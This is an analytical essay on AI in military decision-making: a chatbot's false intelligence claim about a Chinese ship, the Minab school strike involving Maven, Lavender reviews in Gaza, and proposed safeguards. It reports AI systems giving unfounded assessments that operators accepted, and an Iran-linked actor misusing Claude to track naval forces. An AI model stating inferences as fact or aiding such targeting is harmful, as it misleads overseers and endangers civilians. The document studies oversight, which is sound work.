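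CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Schuler relays that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. According to the Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said that errors comparable to the one involving the Chinese ship had happened before.

### Could the operators have known better?

Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, who had information about the manifest and could have compared it with the chatbot's answer. But the term applies only if the analyst had access to evidence against that answer. If the manifest listed the cargo only as "machine parts", for instance, it would not have contradicted the chatbot. Accepting the answer would still have been careless, but the analyst could not have found the error by rereading the manifest.

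The commanders who received the finished report were closer to operator lock-in, because its format hid how the analyst had reached the conclusion. But they were not fully locked in, since they had the authority to stop and their staff could access the underlying intelligence once somebody decided to look.

They probably also had time. A cargo ship at sea moves slowly and is hard to hide, so waiting a few hours would have been far less risky than it would have been for the Patriot crew that saw a missile symbol coming towards it. Any urgency seems to have come mostly from the military's own plans. The incident supports the first step of the claim, in which a system misreads a situation and its assessment reaches people with the power to act. But officials with access to other information rejected the report, which counts against the idea that operators will inevitably confirm the error.

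### What a boarding might have set off

China never had to respond, so the action-counteraction loop did not begin. Anything about what would have happened after a boarding is conjecture.

CNN wrote that any American operation against a Chinese vessel could have led to an armed conflict. The Maritime Executive predicts a serious diplomatic incident, a milder outcome that has a precedent. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was angry, but the two countries did not fight. However, China had agreed to that search, whereas the 2026 plan involved armed Americans boarding a ship during a war.

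A boarding would also have tested the false report, because the boarding party could have opened the containers and found that the components were not there. A missile strike destroys the target before anyone can inspect it. If the search had been quick and peaceful, the Americans might have admitted the mistake within a day.

The danger would have been greater if somebody had died. In Lin-Greenberg's war game, the teams proposed military strikes only when the aircraft they lost had people aboard. A death on the Chinese ship might have led China to respond much more strongly, even if the Americans had not intended to hurt anyone.

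China might also have sent warships to escort its merchant vessels. The escorts would have been defensive, but an American analyst who still believed the report could have seen them as proof that the ships carried something valuable. The analyst would then have been treating China's response to the boarding as new evidence for the false report that led to the boarding.

Chinese leaders would have had the opposite problem. They would have known, or could have found out, what the ship was carrying, so an American claim about nuclear components might have looked to them like an excuse. They probably wouldn't have thought first of a chatbot's mistake.

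The public reaction to CNN's story was calm. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who wanted China and the US to cooperate on AI safety. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned about putting speed before verification. Their comments are a poor guide to what Beijing would have done in the spring, because they were responding months later to a boarding that had not taken place, when Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington.

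### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Reports of the death toll differ. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a figure of at least 175. In July, Σγούρδου's *CNN* (2026), an article for the Greek edition of HuffPost, relayed a figure of 168. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg story about the Pentagon's internal inquiry and gives a toll of more than 150, including 123 children.

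American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command-and-control system that combines military data and recommends targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Military Times article, cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. This helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, or about one every 86 seconds.

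The missile apparently hit where the Americans had aimed it, but the information about the target was old. The site had once been a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CNN's sources said that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the basic problem was that nobody had adequately updated the record after the site changed.

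### A note in the wrong database

Bloomberg reported in June that at least one American analyst, while examining possible Iranian targets in 2019, had discovered that the supposed naval facility was an elementary school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool not connected to the official database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes, so the correction never reached the commanders. At least two databases in which imagery analysts left remarks had the same problem.

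These details come from *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), an internet forum repost of RT's summary of the Bloomberg story. RT is the Russian state broadcaster and has an interest in embarrassing the Pentagon. But *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, from the technology news site The Decoder, also reports that the military missed a note identifying the school.

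The 2019 note is a clear case of missing data producing lock-in. The analyst's correction was in a different system from the official record, so the commanders would not have found any sign of it however carefully they studied that record.

CNN reported in July, as Σγούρδου relays it, that military personnel had ignored warnings that the database contained old information. They were not fully locked in, since the warnings gave them a reason to distrust the record even if they did not know about this particular school. They could have asked for a recent satellite image before approving targets that nobody had examined for years.

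The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help select targets and that people approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. American lawmakers asked whether a person had verified that the target was accurate. Cooper's statement does not answer that question, because somebody can approve a target without verifying it, by confirming only that the record is complete and the commander has the authority to attack.

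### What the investigations found

Turse reported that a preliminary Pentagon finding in March attributed the deaths to a US "targeting error". The military also opened an independent investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Bloomberg's sources said that investigators finished in April. The Pentagon had still not released the results when lawmakers demanded them on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

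In September, Bloomberg described the internal inquiry's conclusions. According to Vedomosti's summary, the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, satellite images not updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) similarly reports that AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. These accounts support the view that AI played a part but do not establish how large a part.

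The strike could probably have happened without AI, because the record was wrong before Maven used it and the unconnected databases were an older problem. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, with no modern AI system involved. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check the target did not contain the embassy's correct location.

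Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to the Decoder, Shanahan also described targeting as a neglected career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work.

A shortage of trained people becomes much more dangerous when software produces more targets. Suppose 2 percent of the records in a target database are out of date, and a careful check catches nine out of ten of those errors. If a staff can check 100 targets a day and attacks only those, it will make an average of 0.2 mistaken strikes a day. If software lets the same staff attack 1,000 targets a day from equally accurate data, but it still checks only 100, the average rises to 18.2. Ten times as many targets then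 lead to 91 times as many mistaken strikes.

The figures in this example are invented, and the Pentagon may have checked far more than a tenth of its targets. But the example shows how AI could have contributed without misidentifying any targets itself. Faster targeting saves civilian lives only if some of the time gained is used to check targets.

### Was there too little time?

The pace on 28 February suggests that nobody could have examined each target carefully that day. But the United States and Israel started the campaign and could choose when to attack, so no incoming missile forced them to approve the first targets within minutes. In Amoroso and colleagues' terms, superiors had induced most of the time pressure, at least for targets they could have prepared in advance.

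The correction had also existed for more than six years, and for most of that time the obstacle was that two databases were not connected. Minab therefore gives only limited support to the third step of the claim, that speed removes the chance to correct an error. The speed of the opening attack may have removed one last opportunity, if a slower campaign would have let somebody order a new image or ask why the record was so old.

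The commanders presumably had the authority to remove the school from the list, but they had no reason to do so as long as the official data described it as a military site. The authority to reject recommendations is of little use to officers who cannot tell which ones are wrong.

### Changes to Maven

Bloomberg reported on 22 September that the US military had modified its AI targeting after the strike. According to Keating's summary, Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

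This might have saved the school, depending on what the software reviews. If it only rereads the official record, it will find the same naval facility. If it also searches the tools where analysts leave notes, it might find the 2019 correction. It could also compare the record with a recent satellite image if it had one, but the inquiry found that the images of the site were out of date.

A rule based on the age of the evidence might be more useful than a general second look. For example, the software could exclude from its recommendations any site whose use nobody had confirmed within the past year, which would not require it to recognise a school. But the rule would reduce the number of targets available on the first day of a war, and commanders might press for exceptions.

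A second review by the same system could also make people less careful. An officer who sees that Maven has "re-reviewed" a target may assume any error has been caught, even if both reviews used the same outdated record.

### Iran called the mistake deliberate

In late March, after the preliminary American finding of a targeting error had become public, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a United Nations debate that the school had suffered a "calculated, phased assault". He may have believed the accusation or made it for political effect. Either way, it resembles Payne's simulated nuclear crises, where opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate moves.

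The American government did little to correct that interpretation. In late June, about two months after the inquiry reportedly ended, President Donald Trump said "maybe it wasn't our missile". An early admission might not have convinced Iran, but it would have given Iranian leaders a reason to consider that the strike was a mistake.

This is still not evidence of an action-counteraction loop. The two countries were already at war, and none of the accounts connects a particular Iranian attack to the strike on the school.

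There is some evidence that the Iranian side used AI too. Schuler reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted an Iran-linked actor who had used Claude to help build software for tracking American naval forces from public information, such as the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast. The actor also used Claude to look for weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. So people on both sides used AI to study the enemy, or at least tried to, but nobody has shown that one side's AI-supported move became the input to the other's next decision.

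The strike on Minab drew scrutiny from outside the military because it killed so many children. A mistaken attack on an empty warehouse might have gone unnoticed, and the targeting system could have recorded it as a success. The head of Airwars, a monitoring group, told Bloomberg that it had tracked about 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran but often could not tell whether the United States or Israel was responsible. That uncertainty makes it harder to trace an error to the system or record that caused it.

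### Lavender and the disputed reviews

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises the question of what human review involves in practice. According to the Israeli publication +972 Magazine, a system called Lavender helped the military identify suspected members of Hamas. Keating cites the magazine's report that early in the war, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

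The magazine's April 2024 investigation relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One of them recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

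Both accounts of the reviews could be partly true, since the military described what its rules required and the officer described what he did. His 20 seconds may also have followed a longer review by another analyst, or they may have been the only review. One officer's recollection cannot establish how long a typical review took across the military. Logs showing who opened each file, for how long and what they read would be much better evidence.

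If the figure of 20 seconds per name is accurate, an officer could review 180 names an hour. If 10 percent were wrong, 18 of those people would not belong on the list. Checking that each person was a man would catch an error only if the system had selected a woman. It would not show whether a man belonged to Hamas, which was the most important thing to check.

An officer given an hour for each name instead of a minute might do no better if the only evidence came from data that Lavender had already used. A phone call to somebody who knew the suspect could be more useful than the extra time. The Israeli military's requirement for an independent examination would therefore be a much stronger safeguard if analysts had separate evidence than if a second person only looked at the same file.

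In the experiments by Shereshevsky and colleagues, Israeli military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted human intelligence officers. This seems to contradict the idea that operators rubber-stamp AI recommendations, but people who distrust a system in an experiment may still approve its recommendations if their superiors reward speed or treat refusal as disobedience. The +972 account describes such pressure, while the military's statement suggests that analysts were expected to use their own judgement.

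The dispute also covers what happened after a strike. According to +972's sources, the military stopped routinely assessing the results of attacks on low-ranking suspects identified by AI, to save time. The sources said they sometimes did not know whether the intended person had died. If so, an officer could not learn from earlier mistakes or tell whether Lavender had become less accurate. The reported error rate came from a sample of several hundred names that staff checked by hand near the start of the war.

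## Proposed safeguards and which part of the loop each one reaches

People approved the strikes in Minab and Gaza, and human approval is still the safeguard governments promise most often. Approval alone guarantees only a delay before each reply. Other proposals would reduce software errors in interpreting the opponent, weaken the replies, or give operators evidence from outside the system.

| Safeguard | Status in late 2026 | Effect on the loop |
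|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over weapons | US policy since 2012, under revision | Adds time, and catches misreadings if the operator has other evidence |
| Human control of nuclear launch | US and Chinese leaders affirmed it in 2024 | Rules out an automatic launch, but not a false warning |
| Training and clear displays | US policy for weapons, a proposal for decision support | Reduce automation bias |
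| Traceable sources and decision logs | Proposals, some of them in draft US law | Make misreadings easier to find |
| Checkpoints at escalation thresholds | Proposal | Add time |
| Battlefield circuit breakers | Proposal | Add time and may weaken replies |
| Hotlines | In use between some rivals | Give operators the opponent's own account |
| Incident rules | In use for ships and aircraft, a proposal for autonomous systems | Remove some alarming or ambiguous moves |

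### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, although Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior officers often talk as if official policy required one.

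The US directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and the operators of these weapons have the least time to decide. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

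Other parts of the directive deal with mistakes like those the Patriot crews made. A weapon's controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 had misunderstood this division. The services must also train operators in a system's limitations and test weapons against an adversary who adapts. These rules should reduce misreading, although no test can include the enemy's actual software.

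The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to most decision support. The boundary is a little blurred, because the directive covers software that identifies possible targets and ranks them for the operator when it is part of a weapon, but not when it is in a separate system like Maven. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, where Scharre expects automation to advance fastest. It would probably not have applied to either commander's software on the river between Arda and Belen.

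### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, though it may have issued one internally.

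A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, which the existing text barely covers. He also raised the possibility that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems into harming civilians or friendly troops. In that case, the adversary would cause the misreading deliberately and choose when it happened.

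The House Armed Services Committee drafted a section on AI-enabled systems for the 2027 defence bill. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the section would require the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called this a "big change". He pointed out that people on a conventional planning staff have different expertise and check one another, whereas nobody can easily tell how an AI system reached its plan.

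The Senate committee's draft contains more on weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the phrase about human judgment into law. It would also require ways to intervene, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would create a repository of failures and near misses. If the repository covered intelligence tools, it could show how often errors like the false report about the Chinese ship occur.

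The Senate draft does not explain what human judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The office that would test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Both drafts date from June, when Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would get through Congress.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS would treat the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover much decision-support software, though perhaps not software like Belen's, which was interpreting a crisis before anyone had decided to attack.

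Suppliers might have provided another check, but the government has moved to prevent it. In February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's conditions, which barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The June memorandum then ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. Anthropic's conditions would not have restricted decision support, and its model Claude was reportedly part of Maven, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

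### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and includes no means of checking compliance. It is useful because it rejects automatic launch, which might make each government slightly less afraid of the other's machines. The Senate committee's draft would go further by banning, in American law, the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch.

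A president could follow either rule and still act on a false warning. A broader American framework from October 2024 banned using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). The word "informing" would protect the role of an officer like Petrov, who judged a warning before it reached the leaders.

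The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum that the framework accompanied, along with its "associated guidance", so the framework has presumably lapsed. The 2026 memorandum also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, so a similar rule may exist unpublished.

These rules would all still allow some use of AI in early warning, and there is a case for it. Scharre explains that nuclear commanders need weapons that always work on a valid order and never work without one. More reliable warning software could help meet both requirements and give leaders more time, provided that somebody can still question its output.

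### Does approval stop an exchange or only delay it?

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argue that human approval may only postpone escalation. They imagine an AI system reporting that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the border between Poland and Lithuania, or that Chinese paratroopers are heading for Taiwan. The system proposes several defensive options, and the commanders, who have only minutes, approve one without being able to verify the report.

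The turn-by-turn example supports this argument. If two commanders approve what their software recommends and each reply is still 1.035 times the real move before it, the approval step slows the exchange, but the moves keep growing. Brown, Gould and Hamilton add that people can make matters worse, as investors did when they sold during the flash crash.

The two examples are less convincing than the general point. Many soldiers and civilians would soon see an invasion across a land border, and a commander could phone a border post to get evidence that did not come from the software. The argument is stronger for signs that only sensors can detect, such as a radar coming on or a launch far inside enemy territory.

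Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, expect people to fail for another reason. In intense combat, sensors and drones would require decisions faster than anyone could make them. A backlog would form, and the people responsible would improvise to clear it. They might approve many recommendations at once, accept recommendations without the required checks, or change the settings without permission so that the machine showed them less information or handled more decisions alone.

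Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli intelligence officer who said of Lavender's targets that "you have another 36,000 waiting". Reviewing that many names would take one person 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. An officer facing such a list has a strong reason to approve names in batches or defer to the system, and official figures might still show a human approval for every name.

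Approval may also change how people see the target. Hill and Gerras cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which participants judged job applicants to be less human when they believed an algorithm had selected them. If officers react to targets the same way, a person working with software might show less mercy than one working without it. However, job applicants differ greatly from military targets. In the Israeli experiments described earlier, officers were also less willing to approve heavy collateral damage on a machine's advice.

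Hill and Gerras reason mostly from psychology and offer no measurements of overloaded officers. Their argument also applies best to battles with thousands of targets, but Belen's commander had to make only three decisions in an hour. Requiring fewer approvals would not solve the problem of a staff that has few decisions to make and poor information.

DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, thinks the phrase "human in the loop" is part of the problem because it sets no standard for how good the human's involvement must be. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on which tasks the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only supervises the loop if it consists of keeping a safe distance. Similarly, an official could truthfully say that a person was in the loop at Minab, although the person had no sign that the target was a school. DiNapoli prefers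 "meaningful human control", which people would exercise at several stages, including when they design a system.

### The case for keeping people

One can defend human approval without claiming that people are reliable. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on the experience of an Army Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment.

It also should not rest on the idea that machines cannot doubt a warning. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, objected that a modern language model could learn caution and reason about why an attacker would launch only five missiles. Claude questioned a false briefing in Payne's tournament, which gives her objection some support.

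The better argument for human control is that a person can have knowledge the system lacks, as Petrov did, and can choose not to respond, as Perroots advised. If software had responded automatically, neither Petrov's knowledge nor Perroots's advice would have made a difference.

Other safeguards depend on human approval. A hotline or a second source of intelligence can change a decision only if somebody is in a position to use it. A government therefore gains little from requiring a signature on every recommendation if the person signing has no other information.

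### Training, records and stated confidence

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement where AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process, and the system would keep readable records of its reasoning. Military lawyers would review the software as they review weapons.

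Naming an accountable person gives that person a reason to ask questions but no new way to answer them. Reviewing every target could catch many errors, but it would take a lot of staff time. If software produced 1,000 targets in a day and each needed ten minutes of review at each of three stages, the reviews would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a large command could review every target if it had enough trained people.

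Records of a system's reasoning would help with some misreadings. A commander in Belen who could see that the 30 percent estimate rested on radars switched on before dawn might have asked what else could explain them. But a record is useful only if it reflects how the system actually reached its answer, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways want acquisition rules to require faithful reasoning traces. At Minab, even a faithful trace would probably have led back to the official database and its old entry for a naval facility.

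Sources therefore need to be dated and traceable, and reports should label inferences such as the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship. An independent check also has to use different data.

Confidence levels need similar care, because a percentage can depend on an unstated assumption that the opponent is acting on its own initiative. Suppose Ardan officers think there is a 30 percent chance that Belen is planning a strike, and Belen then jams their radars. If Belen would jam them 80 percent of the time when planning a strike and only 5 percent of the time otherwise, the chance of a planned strike rises to 87 percent.

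But Arda has just brought guns within range, and Belen might jam the radars out of fear 60 percent of the time even with no such plan. In that case, the chance that Belen has a plan rises only to 36 percent. The jamming is weak evidence of a plan because Arda's own move explains it almost as well. All these probabilities are invented, but a display could routinely show how likely an enemy move would be if the enemy were only reacting. This would reduce misreading when the operator is most likely to take the move as proof of hostility, and it would take no extra time.

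Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend testing decision-support systems in simulated crises, including ones with time pressure and a risk of escalation. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The most informative test for an action-counteraction loop would have a second system play the adversary and measure whether its responses escalated.

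The last proposal is to train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise how these systems fail. This training would help a locked-in officer only indirectly, by persuading the officer to demand another source before a crisis begins.

### Checkpoints at escalation thresholds

In the second part of their essay, Annett and Giordano propose requiring a human decision whenever a conflict reaches a defined level of escalation. Their model would adjust a system's autonomy to the risk, with more human involvement when the danger is greater and more automation when time is short. They also call for transparent outputs and logs that an investigator can audit.

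A checkpoint works better against a sudden jump than against a series of moves that are each only slightly stronger than the last. In the turn-by-turn example, an exchange that begins at 100 and grows by 7.1 percent with each round trip does not pass 150 until the sixth. If the checkpoint were at 150, nobody would have to question the software before then, and by that time the commander would have a long record of enemy moves that all seemed hostile.

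The rule could instead require a review after a set number of exchanges, however mild. It could also require the officer to read something the decision-support system did not produce, such as a report from an observer or a diplomat, because extra time alone does little for a locked-in officer.

Adjustable autonomy creates a risk that an opponent will interpret a routine change of setting as a threat, since players in RAND's war game increased their systems' autonomy to show resolve. A crisis that is both dangerous and fast would also meet both Annett and Giordano's condition for more human involvement and their condition for less.

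### Circuit breakers for the battlefield

Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose circuit breakers modelled on those in financial markets. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, which might combine the numbers of combatants and fronts with the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to include a breaker tied to that measure. If the measure rose too quickly, the breakers would pause or reduce offensive action on all sides while surveillance continued, so that commanders could work out what was happening.

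A breaker like this is one of the few proposals that would act on both opponents at once. If people used the pause to correct errors, it would make the exchange less intense as well as slower. No government appears to have adopted one, and the idea faces three serious problems.

Measurement is difficult because the armies have no shared figure like a market price, and each must estimate the other's activity. Suppose both sides agree to pause when enemy activity reaches 150, but Arda's software still overestimates it by 15 percent. Arda's breaker would trip when Belen's real activity was about 130. Belen, whose software is accurate, would continue until Arda's activity reached 150. Arda would stop alone, and its commanders would probably then remove the breaker.

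Verification would be even harder. Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for international cooperation. Its inspectors can count shells and visit factories, but an inspector who examined a breaker's code could not be sure the same code was running in the field a week later. Each side would also be unwilling to show the other how its systems make combat decisions.

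The breaker could also benefit an aggressor. A force could seize a bridge with an attack just below the limit, and the defender's counter-attack might then trip the breaker, leaving the aggressor holding the bridge. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest measuring subtler forms of aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that preventing a wider war may mean a defender loses some ground.

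A right to respond in proportion brings back the original problem. If both sides still overestimated every move by 15 percent and matched what they perceived, each response would be 15 percent larger than the move it answered. To stop this escalation, both would have to answer with less than 87 percent of what they perceived.

One side could limit its own software without a treaty. Suppose Arda's system could not recommend a reply more than half as strong as the move it detected unless a senior commander authorized it. Even if both systems still overestimated by 15 percent and Belen changed nothing, the exchange would shrink by about 40 percent with each round trip. The commander's override would protect Arda if Belen were an aggressor.

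### Hotlines and notification

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their leaders' messages travelled. It carried text, which left less room for mistranslation than a conversation. In a separate 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, if either event could create a risk of nuclear war.

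Communication channels between opponents reach the part of the loop that better software cannot, because they let one side ask the other what a move meant. If the Ardan commander had told Belen at 05:15 that the border sensors had failed and that two radars were about to come on, Belen's staff could have compared the message with a weather report. The sender may be lying, so a message is most useful when it contains something the recipient can check.

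A channel also doesn't help if nobody uses it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. The models in Payne's tournament likewise produced no explanations of their accidents. The 1971 approach has an advantage here because the duty to notify is already in place when a crisis gives someone a motive to stay silent. A modern version could require a government to report quickly when an automated system has acted outside its orders.

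### Rules for encounters

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after their ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years. Ships had to stay clear of one another and use agreed signals. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss incidents.

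Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It might set a minimum distance between drones and crewed aircraft, or require a recognisable signal before a drone turns back. Such rules reduce misreading by removing some of the moves that look like an attack. They also restrain the first move, so the other side has less to respond to.

Agreed distances between forces are easier to verify than circuit breakers because both sides can see what a ship or drone does without inspecting its software. If an aircraft crosses the agreed distance, the other side can complain about that specific breach through an existing channel and does not need to infer a plan for war.

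The 1972 agreement was also limited to encounters on and over the high seas, so it did not govern the American mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in April 1983. An agreement about drones would likewise apply only to encounters that negotiators had foreseen, and it would not cover decision-support software.

### International statements on automation bias

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limitations and can reduce the risk of automation bias. It applies to decision support as well as weapons. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not require states to give operators a second source of evidence.

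At the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, proposals from the United States and several allies have included measures against automation bias in operators. Other governments have focused on the standard of control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgment and care, and British policy refers to appropriate human oversight. States can agree on any of these phrases and still disagree about what an officer must know before approving an attack.

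Governments met in Geneva again in early March 2026, days after the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's conditions. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took that decision as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, but it works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a strong text. The process covers weapons, so even a treaty that satisfied all 42 states could still leave a commander free to rely on a single intelligence system when deciding whether to move artillery.

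### The military case against slowing down

Many officers and officials see delay as a danger in itself. Hill and Gerras argue that even a short human pause can break the coordination among large numbers of drones and sensors. By the time a person approves the first recommendation, the battlefield has changed and the next one is out of date. The White House memorandum also makes a competitive argument, asserting that rivals use military AI with little regard for human oversight.

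The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A 30 November memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports congressional oversight, warns that restrictions may outlast the weaknesses that justified them.

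The military argument is hard to answer when missiles are already approaching, because a crew that must request permission for each interception may lose the ship or base it is defending. Hawley raised this objection to the 2003 restrictions on Patriot. Directive 3000.09 addresses it by letting people set limits in advance and supervise an automatic defence.

The argument is much weaker for decisions about whether to widen a conflict. Forces seldom have to move guns to a river bank or board a cargo ship within a minute. Scharre thinks that adding autonomy would make a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis more brittle. He also observes that in past military revolutions, the side that worked out how best to use a technology gained more than the side that had it first.

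Several safeguards slow decisions in a crisis little or not at all. Staff can connect two databases, correct a consistent overestimate or record the date of every source long before the first alert. Incident rules take effect without anyone having to pause. Checkpoints and other measures that add time can be limited to moves that would widen a conflict and exclude missile defence, though software cannot always distinguish between such moves and missile defence.

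Gallego's letter adds a military reason for caution. American forces depend on other countries for access to bases and airspace. If a hastily fielded system killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, the ally might withdraw that access, and American forces would have to operate from farther away.
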